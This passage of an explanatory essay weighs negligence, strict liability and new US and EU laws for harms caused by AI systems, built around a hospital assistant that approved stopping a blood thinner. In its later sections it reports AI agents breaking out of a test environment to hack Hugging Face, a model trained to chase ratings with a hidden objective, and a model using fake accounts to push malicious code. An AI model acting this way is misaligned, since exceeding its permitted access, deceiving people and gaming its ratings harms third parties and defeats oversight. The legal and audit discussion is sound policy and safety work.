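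Suppose the hospital's deployer earns $30,000 a year from questions about stopping a drug, and these questions cause all of the expected harm of $96,000. Suppose also, for now, that the deployer could not have used the fixed message about stopping medicines, so it had already taken due care.

| Average yearly result | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer, if it answers these questions | Gains $30,000 | Loses $66,000 |
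| Patients, if it answers them | Lose $96,000 | Receive compensation for their losses |
| Deployer, if it stops answering them | $0 | $0 |

Under negligence, the deployer keeps letting the assistant answer these questions. Under strict liability, the deployer would do better to limit the assistant to safer topics and send these patients to a pharmacist. It could also raise its price, as Shavell's taxi drivers do when they have to pay for injuries to pedestrians. If the hospital group would pay at least $66,000 more for the assistant to keep answering these questions, doing so may be worth the risk.

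The $20,000 fixed message halves the harm but doesn't change the decision. With it, the deployer would gain $10,000 a year under a negligence rule and lose $38,000 a year under strict liability.

Strict liability would not, however, have made the deployer run the test of 150,000 conversations, because the test would still have cost about eight times as much as it saved. It can improve safety by encouraging precautions that courts don't think to require, such as research. If the deployer could invent an automatic checker for $60,000 that removed the fault, a court probably wouldn't call the deployer negligent for not doing so. Under strict liability, the checker would let the deployer earn $30,000 a year from these questions without paying for strokes, and would recover its cost in two years.

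Weil relies on the same distinction. He writes that if he runs someone over in his SUV, a court will ask whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car. Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence law, because courts can find that an activity is too dangerous to do at all. He quotes a British judge who said in 1951 that people should not play cricket on a ground where the game creates a substantial risk.

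On that view, a court could decide that it was unreasonable to answer a kind of question when the answers cause $96,000 of harm and earn $30,000. Negligence would then give the deployer the same reason to stop answering those questions. Shavell argues that courts rarely go that far because they would have to decide how many miles someone should drive, or how much an industry should produce. A judge could perhaps find out how much the answers to one kind of question earn, but deciding how widely a company should sell a general-purpose model would be much harder.

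It also matters that the patient was using the assistant rather than a bystander. Shavell shows that negligence can work well when customers know the risk. People who know how often a restaurant causes food poisoning will weigh that risk along with the price when they decide whether to eat there. But the hospital's patients didn't know how often the assistant gave bad advice, and its standing warning didn't tell them. When customers misjudge a risk, strict liability works better in Shavell's model because the price includes the cost of the expected harm, whether or not customers know about it.

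Patients can also be careless, so Shavell considers a version of strict liability in which a careless victim cannot recover damages. This version is still imperfect, because the company will choose the right amount of activity only if it bears the whole loss, and patients will choose the right amount of theirs only if they bear the whole loss too. No rule for dividing the loss between them can achieve both. In the hospital case, it seems more important to influence the deployer, which knows far more about the product and can change it for everyone.

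### Honoré on taking the bad with the good

An efficient rule may still be unfair to a company that did nothing wrong. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré tried to give strict liability a moral basis. According to *Outcome Responsibility* (Zellentin, 2018), he compared acting under uncertainty to making an implicit bet. People take the credit and profit when things go well, so they should also bear the loss when things go badly, even if they are not to blame. David Miller, who developed the idea, gives the example of a person who takes a reasonable risk by lighting a bonfire and loses the bet when it sets fire to a neighbour's shed.

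Honoré thought such a system was fair if it was impartial, reciprocal and beneficial over time. The deployer's position fits this quite well, since it collects fees every year and, with the fixed message in place, can expect a serious injury about once in 42 years. If it kept the fees and left the patient with the loss, the arrangement would not be reciprocal.

The deployer could answer that patients are betting too, since they also gain from the assistant. But Honoré and Miller count an act as a bet only if the person could be expected to find out and consider beforehand what might go wrong. The deployer knew that a test of 5,000 conversations could miss a rare fault, while the patient knew only that the hospital had supplied the assistant and that a notice said to ask a doctor.

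Zellentin describes several objections. Honoré argues partly that people would rather accept responsibility for their accidents than have others treat them as incompetent. Stephen Perry asks why that wish should justify a general practice of holding people responsible. The wish is an even weaker reason to hold a company responsible, since a company has no self-respect to protect. Arthur Ripstein argues that what someone actually knew should matter, rather than what they should have known. Some critics also complain that the main defence of the system is that it benefits people overall. If so, Honoré has given a good reason to adopt strict liability but hasn't shown that the person who caused the harm already owes anything.

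Zellentin notes that defending a rule as useful justifies applying it only to future conduct. It would be unfair to make someone pay under a rule that did not exist when they acted. A deployer that knows the rule in advance can raise its price, buy insurance or stay out of the business, so it has little reason to complain if it has to pay. Honoré's argument is less convincing for volunteers who give a model away, because they would bear the losses while other people received most of the gains.

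### Judging agents that have no intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, start instead from the problem that some legal rules depend on what a person intended or knew, so companies might escape them by using software that has no intentions. In American law, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. If a language model invents a crime and attributes it to a politician, there may be no such state of mind to prove.

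In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose judging AI programs by objective standards rather than actual intent. Courts would either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or compare its conduct with an external standard such as reasonable care. They argue that rules about state of mind exist largely to protect human freedom, since people who fear lawsuits may stop speaking, and that a program has no such fear. People and companies would still pay. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) similarly list factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person.

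Ayres and Balkin's proposal is less clear about the patient's claim. They say that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. If a hospital pharmacist had carelessly told the patient that stopping the blood thinner was fine, the hospital would have had to pay, so on this view it should pay for the assistant's answer too. But they also say that designers should be liable if they were negligent in designing and training a model, and in the altered case the deployer was not negligent. When everyone was careful, the patient's claim can therefore succeed only if the court compares the assistant's answer with what a pharmacist would have said, rather than comparing the deployer's work with what a careful company would have done.

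### Weil on risks too large to insure

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) is mainly concerned with disasters so large that no court could make the company pay for them. Weil proposes making the company pay for that danger earlier, through punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

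He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug and deceives people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, for a total of $10 million. A court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

The $2 billion award matches the danger only if every company that takes this risk ends up in court over a smaller harm. If only one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect. Weil recognises that punitive damages depend on how common these smaller harms are. If there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, he writes, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but if there are only ten, they can cover far less. In a discussion of *Tort law can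 play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also concedes that companies might learn to prevent the smaller harms without doing much about the catastrophe.

Weil acknowledges that existing law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award many times the victim's loss, whereas his example multiplies the loss by 200. The patient's stroke would not justify such an award anyway, since bad advice about a blood thinner isn't evidence that the assistant nearly caused a disaster. The Hugging Face incident is a better candidate, because the models got out of a test environment that was supposed to contain them.

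### Would useful products disappear?

Strict liability may discourage useful work. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) reports Kevin Frazier's worry that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil replies that companies will hold back only when the risks exceed the benefits, and that they should hold back in those cases.

That reply works if the deployer receives most of the benefits. Suppose the assistant's answers about stopping drugs also save other people $100,000 a year, for instance by freeing doctors' time, and the deployer can't charge for this. The total benefit is $130,000, more than the $96,000 of harm, but under strict liability the deployer loses $66,000 and stops offering the answers. Ramakrishnan makes this objection about AI models in general, and prefers negligence partly because courts can take such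 benefits into account.

Weil would have the company pay for the harm and the government subsidise the benefits. A $66,000 subsidy would solve the problem here if someone knew the figures and was willing to pay. That seems possible for a specialised medical product, but nobody could work out the right amount with much confidence for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses.

Strict liability also needs limits on which harms it covers. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a digital wallet. Few people would make the developer pay for that theft, just as nobody makes a driving instructor pay for a burglary committed by a former student.

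### Harms too large to pay

Bankruptcy limits what a company can lose, which weakens its reason to be careful. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety regimes. The table shows what each would cost under strict liability, first with only the developer's own assets available to victims, then with compulsory insurance that raises the amount available to $50 billion. The insurance figures assume that premiums equal expected payouts.

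| Safety regime | Its cost | Remaining risk | Total expected cost to the developer, uninsured | Total expected cost to the developer, insured | Total expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $510m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $300m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $250m | $400m |

The comprehensive regime would be best for society, but the uninsured developer would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule works better in such cases, because a company can escape liability by taking more care. His figures only partly support this. If courts required the advanced regime, the developer would comply, since its cost would be $50 million with no liability, rather than $60 million. But complying with the comprehensive regime would cost $200 million, so if courts required that, the developer would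 still do better to buy the basic regime and risk bankruptcy.

The insurance makes the comprehensive regime the cheapest choice, but only if the insurer can tell which regime the developer has adopted. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that insurers would have good reason to find out, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays, by contrast, has a reason to be lenient. But insurance can't replace liability, because a company that victims cannot sue has little to insure against. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear their costs.

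Some harms are too large for insurers as well. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and accepts that no private fund could cover a loss of that size. He suggests requiring all the leading developers to contribute when one of them causes such a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators must after an accident at any reactor. Each developer would have a reason to care how its rivals behave. The government could cover part of the remaining loss, although that would help the victims more than it would encourage caution.

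Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims are already insured. If a patient's health insurance pays for treatment after a stroke, and the assistant's price includes the cost of insuring the deployer, the patient may be paying twice for some of the same protection. Geistfeld argues that strict liability could leave patients worse off unless it makes the product sufficiently safer. His objection is weaker where the patient's own insurance would leave large losses uncovered, such as years of lost earnings.

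### When the cause is uncertain

Under strict liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove fault but must still prove that the assistant caused the harm. The patient already wanted to stop the blood thinner and might have done so whatever the assistant said. Some people have strokes even while taking the drug.

Suppose 60% of patients who stop taking a drug after an AI assistant's bad answer would otherwise have kept taking it, and that doing so would have prevented two-thirds of their strokes. The chance that the answer caused any one patient's stroke is then 0.6 × 2/3, or 40%. Civil courts usually require proof that causation is more likely than not, so every such patient would lose, and the deployer would pay nothing even though its assistant caused 40% of the strokes.

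A court could instead award 40% of the loss, or $800,000, in every case. Some American courts do something similar when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery. Victims whose strokes had another cause would receive money, and victims of the assistant would receive too little, but the deployer would pay the right total. The conversation records would help with the remaining doubt, since they may show whether the patient had already decided to stop or was asking for advice.

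### Dividing the bill

The developer, the deployer and the hospital group all contributed to the bad answer. One way to divide the cost is by each party's share of the fault. Colorado has adopted this method for some discrimination claims, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). The method fails in the altered case because no one was at fault.

Suppose a court instead assigns 10% of the $2 million to the developer, 70% to the deployer and 20% to the hospital group, but the deployer has only $300,000 left. If each party owes only its own share, the patient receives $900,000 and bears the other $1.1 million. Under joint and several liability, the patient can seek the full amount from any of the three, and whichever one pays can then claim the others' shares from them. The developer and the hospital group, which chose to do business with the deployer, then bear the risk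 that it runs out of money.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would make only the developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophes, partly because smaller companies can do little to test or repair those models. In the hospital case, by contrast, the deployer chose patients' ratings as the objective and could change the assistant, so it should bear most of the final cost. The patient should still be able to claim from the hospital group first, and the three organisations should then settle how to divide the cost among themselves.

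A public fund could pay the patient without any of these arguments. But if every company in the industry paid the same levy into the fund, the deployer would save no money by having its system stop answering the dangerous questions.

### What the money does not settle

Paying the $2 million under strict liability would not show that the deployer was to blame, or explain to the patient what went wrong. Ramakrishnan notes that people who don't have to prove fault have less reason to investigate how a company tested its product and publicise what they find. The patient might be paid within months and never learn that the training had rewarded the assistant for agreeing. If the insurer handled the claim, the engineer who chose the ratings might never hear about the stroke.

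Strict liability also lets a company keep causing injuries as long as it can pay for them. If answering questions about stopping a drug earned the deployer $150,000 a year instead of $30,000, it would make a profit even after paying for all the expected harm, so by Shavell's calculation it should continue. A patient might reasonably object that a company should not be allowed to cause strokes just because it compensates the victims fairly.

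## What the law provides in late 2026

In the altered hospital case, where everyone took reasonable care, an American patient could well receive no compensation. Most American claims require proof that someone was careless or that a better design was available. A patient in the European Union would have a much better chance, because the EU has rewritten its product liability law to cover software. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

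### Negligence in the United States

Injury claims in the United States mostly fall under state law. California generally holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to a summary by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee. Since 1 January 2026, a further section, reprinted in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

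The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition narrow. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and point to someone else's fault. So the deployer couldn't tell a California court that the assistant had acted on its own, but the patient would still have to show that the deployer was careless. The missing $20,000 message might prove carelessness in the original case, but the altered case has no such omission, so the claim fails.

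Legal experts expect foreseeability to decide many of these cases, according to the Korean news report *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (정, 2026). A company that knew of a danger and did nothing would be exposed to liability, but it would be hard to sue one that had not expected what its model did.

### Whether a model is a product

Product liability could help the patient, but only if the assistant counts as a product. The best-known ruling on this came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued the maker of an app that lets users talk to invented characters after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas its characters expressed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as a sign that courts are starting to treat AI systems as products.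 The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

The judge's distinction between an app's defects and its ideas matters a great deal for claims about bad advice. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after picking and eating wild mushrooms. They had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and the court held that product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book. The deployer would argue that its assistant's answer was also information. The patient would therefore do better to base a claim on the training that rewarded the assistant for agreeing than on the answer itself.

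Once something counts as a product, California law is more favorable to claimants than the law in many other states. Under a 1978 decision, Barker v. Lull Engineering, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A design is also defective if it caused the injury and the company cannot prove that its benefits outweigh its risks. Neither test depends directly on whether the company was careful, so the patient in the altered case would have a real argument.

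The deployer might still win on the second test. With the fixed message in place, the remaining harm averages $48,000 a year, and an assistant that handles 2.4 million conversations a year may well be worth more than that to patients. The consumer-expectations test looks more promising for the patient, since few people expect a hospital's assistant to approve stopping a blood thinner. But California courts reserve that test for products whose safety ordinary people can judge from experience, and it is unclear whether a language model qualifies.

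The patient would bring either claim against the deployer or the developer. American courts generally treat hospitals as providing services, so the patient would need to prove negligence to recover damages from the hospital group.

### Agency law

Agency law makes one party legally responsible for what another does on its behalf. In Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and none hired him. He alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The judge has not found that Workday discriminated.

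The agent in that theory is the company Workday, not its software. The case also shows that a lack of intent doesn't always protect a defendant, because some American discrimination law covers practices that have unequal effects even when nobody meant to discriminate. The patient has no comparable rule to rely on. Agency law might make the hospital group liable for the deployer's carelessness, but in the altered case the deployer wasn't careless.

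The security expert Bruce Schneier would go further. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as it treats human employees who sign contracts or write summaries. He cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline then refused. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost.

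The Canadian ruling is weaker support for treating a program as an agent than it seems, because the small-claims tribunal found Air Canada negligent for not taking reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. American agency law does not yet recognize programs as agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of that law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

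### The hacking statute and intent

Criminal law depends on states of mind even more than tort law does. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face break-in would make them read like an indictment with a confession in it.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits the incident badly. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. No human at OpenAI told the models to break in. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the current statute.

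Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, disagrees. He thinks only the first company whose models hacked someone could claim not to have known that they might. After several incidents, he says, a repeat is at a minimum "knowing". But a company in that position knows only of a risk that its models may break into some computer somewhere. Ignoring that risk would be good evidence of recklessness, which falls short of the knowing or intentional access the statute requires.

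Weil warns that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). His warning seems right about criminal law, but in civil law it holds mainly when the company was careful, because the victim of a careless company can still sue for negligence.

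A group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center has proposed sorting AI systems as medieval English law sorted animals, by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be held to account for them. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) compares dangerous systems under human control to pit bulls, whose owners are liable, and dangerous systems without an accountable owner to wolves. Farrar calls the OpenAI agents an early version of a wolf, which seems wrong, since everyone knew within weeks whose agents they were. The hospital's assistant isn't a wolf either, because three organisations are behind it. In both cases, it is hard to decide what an identified owner must pay for.

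### Lawsuits and investigations after the summer of 2026

On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's position that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by knowingly causing Hugging Face's systems to be accessed without permission, according to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

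LASST was not the victim, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. Private claimants under that law can obtain injunctions but not damages, and they must have lost money or property themselves. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident instead of doing other work. It wants an order forbidding OpenAI to access computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. LASST's founder said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was not taking action.

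The complaint anticipates the argument that the agents did the hacking, and relies on California's new bar on the autonomy defence to block it. But barring a defence doesn't prove the claim, because the computer crime law still requires that the defendant acted knowingly. The complaint cites evidence that some agents' written reasoning described their actions as out of scope and unethical. Courts routinely treat employees' knowledge as their employer's. If a court did the same with agents, LASST's difficulty in proving knowledge would largely disappear, but the court would be treating a program's output as knowledge.

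Public authorities are also involved:

- Florida's attorney general, who had sued OpenAI in June, asked a court on 28 September to block it from developing models without independent oversight.
- The Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible harm to consumers.
- California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 1 October over cybersecurity incidents.
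- Fifteen states sent OpenAI a joint letter telling it to preserve its records and stop the tests until it could show they were safe.

The states' demand for records could matter most to later claimants, who would need those records to show what OpenAI's staff knew before the break-in. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly describes OpenAI as having released the model. OpenAI was still testing it internally, and that difference could decide a product liability claim.

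These cases were at an early stage in October, and none of them was a claim by a victim for compensation.

### Whether reasonable care is a defence in the proposed laws

Several American proposals would change the rules. For someone harmed through no one's fault, the most important difference between them is whether a developer that took reasonable care would still have to pay.

| Proposal | Harm it covers | Would reasonable care excuse the developer? | Status |
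|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Harm caused by AI systems in general | Yes for a claim about careless design, but not for every kind of claim | Senate bill, introduced in September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by AI agents | Yes, if its safeguards were reasonable | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Harm caused by developers' AI | No | House draft, released in October 2026 |
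| Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm | Catastrophes caused by the most advanced models | No | Model text, published in July 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act, a bill written by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would class AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court, according to their summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Under the text on congress.wiki, a person bringing a design claim would have to prove that the developer failed to use reasonable care. But Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* lists strict liability as a separate ground. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes that ground as covering unreasonably dangerous defects already present when the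 system was deployed. The assistant's fault was present from the start, so the patient in the altered case would argue that it was unreasonably dangerous.

The bill would also make a deployer liable if it substantially modified the system. Further training on patients' ratings probably counts as a substantial modification, since it caused the assistant's bad answers.

Hawley's other bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, would amend the federal hacking law. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley talks about products made "in a reckless kind of way", but "should have known" is the language of negligence, a low threshold for a crime. Murphy has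 said that executives could go to prison. The bill would close much of the gap left by the intent requirement, but a developer with reasonable safeguards would still not be liable, and it would not help the patient, whose harm did not involve hacking.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. This proposal comes closest to what the patient in the altered case needs. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it aims to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Someone who used the assistant might not count as a third party, and the company most at fault in the original case is a deployer.

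The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposes strict liability without proof of a defect, but only if a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, causes $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. The hospital's assistant causes 0.048 serious injuries a year in the original case, so more than 10,000 hospital groups would have to use it before serious injuries averaged 500 a year.

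The Future of Life Institute's other model bill, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), has no such threshold. It would class the most advanced models as products under state law and treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers expect their customers to train models further, so the developer of the hospital's model would probably still count as the manufacturer. The patient would still have to prove a defect, and courts would consider how rigorously the developer had tested the model, so the case would again depend partly on whether the developer took reasonable care.

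At the Senate hearing, Ohm suggested a narrower form of strict liability. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that it would cover serious physical injuries and deaths linked to AI cyber incidents, and would apply to deployers as well as developers.

### The White House position

The Trump administration wants to rely on liability instead of new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. The administration has added safety commitments, which AI executives signed on 29 September and Trump called "morally binding".

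Taken literally, Bessent's sentence describes strict liability. Under existing law, creators are often liable only if they were careless, and under the hacking statute only if they acted knowingly. An administration that wanted to make creators liable for everything their models generate would have to change the law, and Trahan's draft would come closer to that than existing law does.

Congress could also weaken the liability rules that states already have. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a federal duty of care and override state AI laws, possibly including California's bar on the autonomy defence. A separate framework from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability claims, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026).

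### The European Union's new product rules

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law. Member states must write its rules into their own law by 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must compensate people for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data caused by its defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health. Only human beings can claim, so a company such as Hugging Face could not.

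Software now counts as a product, including AI systems that run on a company's servers. The only exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. In the hospital case, the deployer would be the manufacturer of the assistant, and the developer would be the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the component made the assistant defective, each would be liable to the patient for the full amount. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

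The deployer could still argue that advice is information, which the directive's recitals exclude from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a reader who had a toxic skin reaction after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to put grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours. The author had meant minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An assistant differs from a newspaper because it is software that produces the advice, and the patient can point to a fault in how it does so. No European court has yet ruled on that distinction under the new directive.

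A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The deployer's standing warning would do little to help the deployer, because under the directive's recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. UIC Law Library points out that such learning makes it hard to speak of a fixed design, since a chatbot that was safe at launch may later become harmful. The directive keeps a manufacturer liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, and extends liability to defects that arise later from software or updates under the manufacturer's control.

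This conflicts with Matthias's view that a manufacturer should not answer for what its machine learns after delivery, although he was writing about blame and the directive imposes only a duty to pay.

### Presumptions that help the claimant

Patients can rarely look inside a model, so the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. A court must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

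- The company failed to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use.

If the claimant has proved a defect and the injury is of a kind that typically follows from it, as a stroke after stopping a blood thinner clearly is, the court must also presume causation. This presumption would help patients who could show only a 40% chance that the bad answer caused their stroke and would therefore lose in most American courts. The deployer could try to rebut it with the conversation records or with the statistics behind the 40% figure.

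If a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The company can rebut the resulting presumption too.

### Claims based on fault

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and has since withdrawn it. Claims against the hospital group for careless use of the assistant therefore depend on each country's own law. The directive would have done little in the altered case, since it required someone to be at fault.

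National courts are also deciding who is liable for what AI systems say. In June 2026 a German court ruled that Google was liable for false statements in the AI summaries shown with its search results. Schneier reports that the court rejected Google's arguments that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities.

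Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of 10% and 5 trillion searches a year. This estimate is too high unless every search displays a summary, but the true number is still likely to be enormous. The ruling would make it harder for the hospital group to deny responsibility for what its assistant told the patient. But it concerns false statements and does not establish that a careful hospital must pay damages for a stroke.

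### The defence for risks that science could not detect

The new directive keeps the development-risk defence, which could leave some victims without compensation. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This must hold from the product's release for as long as the manufacturer controls it.

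This defence is much harder to establish than reasonable care. It depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the deployer knew. OpenAI had already explained in 2025 how users' approval could make a model too agreeable. A test of 150,000 conversations would also have had a 95% chance of revealing the assistant's fault. That test would have cost $750,000, far more than it was expected to save, so the deployer was not negligent under the Hand test for skipping it. Under the directive, however, what matters is whether the defect could be discovered, and the text does not mention cost. If cost is therefore irrelevant, the defence fails and the patient in the altered case wins compensation, in an amount set by national law.

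A 1995 German case supports a strict reading. The Federal Court of Justice refused the defence to a drinks company after a reused mineral water bottle exploded because of a tiny crack. People already knew that such bottles could crack, but the company could not find every cracked one. People also know that language models sometimes give bad advice. But a company could argue that the ruling does not apply, because the court was dealing with a flaw in a single bottle and the assistant's flaw is in every copy.

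Now suppose the assistant gave its bad answer once in 50 billion conversations, and only after an odd combination of words. Testers would need about 150 billion conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At $5 each, those would cost $750 billion. If no other method could reveal the fault, a court would have to decide whether a defect "could be discovered" if testers could have found it only by luck. If the court said no, the manufacturer would owe nothing, and the patient would bear the loss, as in a negligence system.

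Member states can close this gap. The directive allows them to keep existing rules that make manufacturers pay even for undetectable defects, and to introduce new ones for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence under the 1985 law. Two patients with the same assistant and the same stroke could therefore get different results from their claims, depending on which EU country's law applied.

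## What alignment work could do to close the gaps

Whether anyone could have discovered a defect, and how much effort that would have taken, depends on the tools available. Alignment research tries to make AI models behave as people intend and to check whether they do. Some of this work could give developers and deployers the knowledge and control that someone must have to be blamed for harm. Other work could help them explain why a model gave a bad answer that someone followed.

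| What people lack | Work that might supply it | What it could provide in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what a model may do | Tests and audits before release, and review of conversations afterwards | A warning that the assistant sometimes agrees to stopping a needed drug |
| Control over what it does | Written behaviour specifications, and training that carries them into new situations | A way to make the assistant send these patients to a doctor |
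| Knowledge of what caused an answer | Tracing the answer to training examples and internal patterns | Evidence about whether patients' ratings were the source |
| An account of the reasons for an answer | Written reasoning, and training models to admit misconduct | Possibly, why the assistant agreed with this patient |

### Tests and audits

Behavioural testing means giving a model many prompts and grading its replies, as the deployer's clinicians did. An alignment audit is broader because auditors look for bad tendencies that nobody has described to them, and may also examine the model's training data and internal activity.

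In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested such audits on a model with a known fault. They had trained it to give replies that the scoring programs used in training would rate highly, even where users would dislike them. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about the fault. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

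That fault resembles the one in the hospital's assistant, which learned to earn high ratings. The deployer holds the ratings and the model file, while the hospital group can only query the product, so it is fair to expect the deployer to know more. But Marks's model showed its odd habits often, and an audit is less likely to notice a habit that appears once in 50,000 conversations.

Testing is also less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's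 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code.

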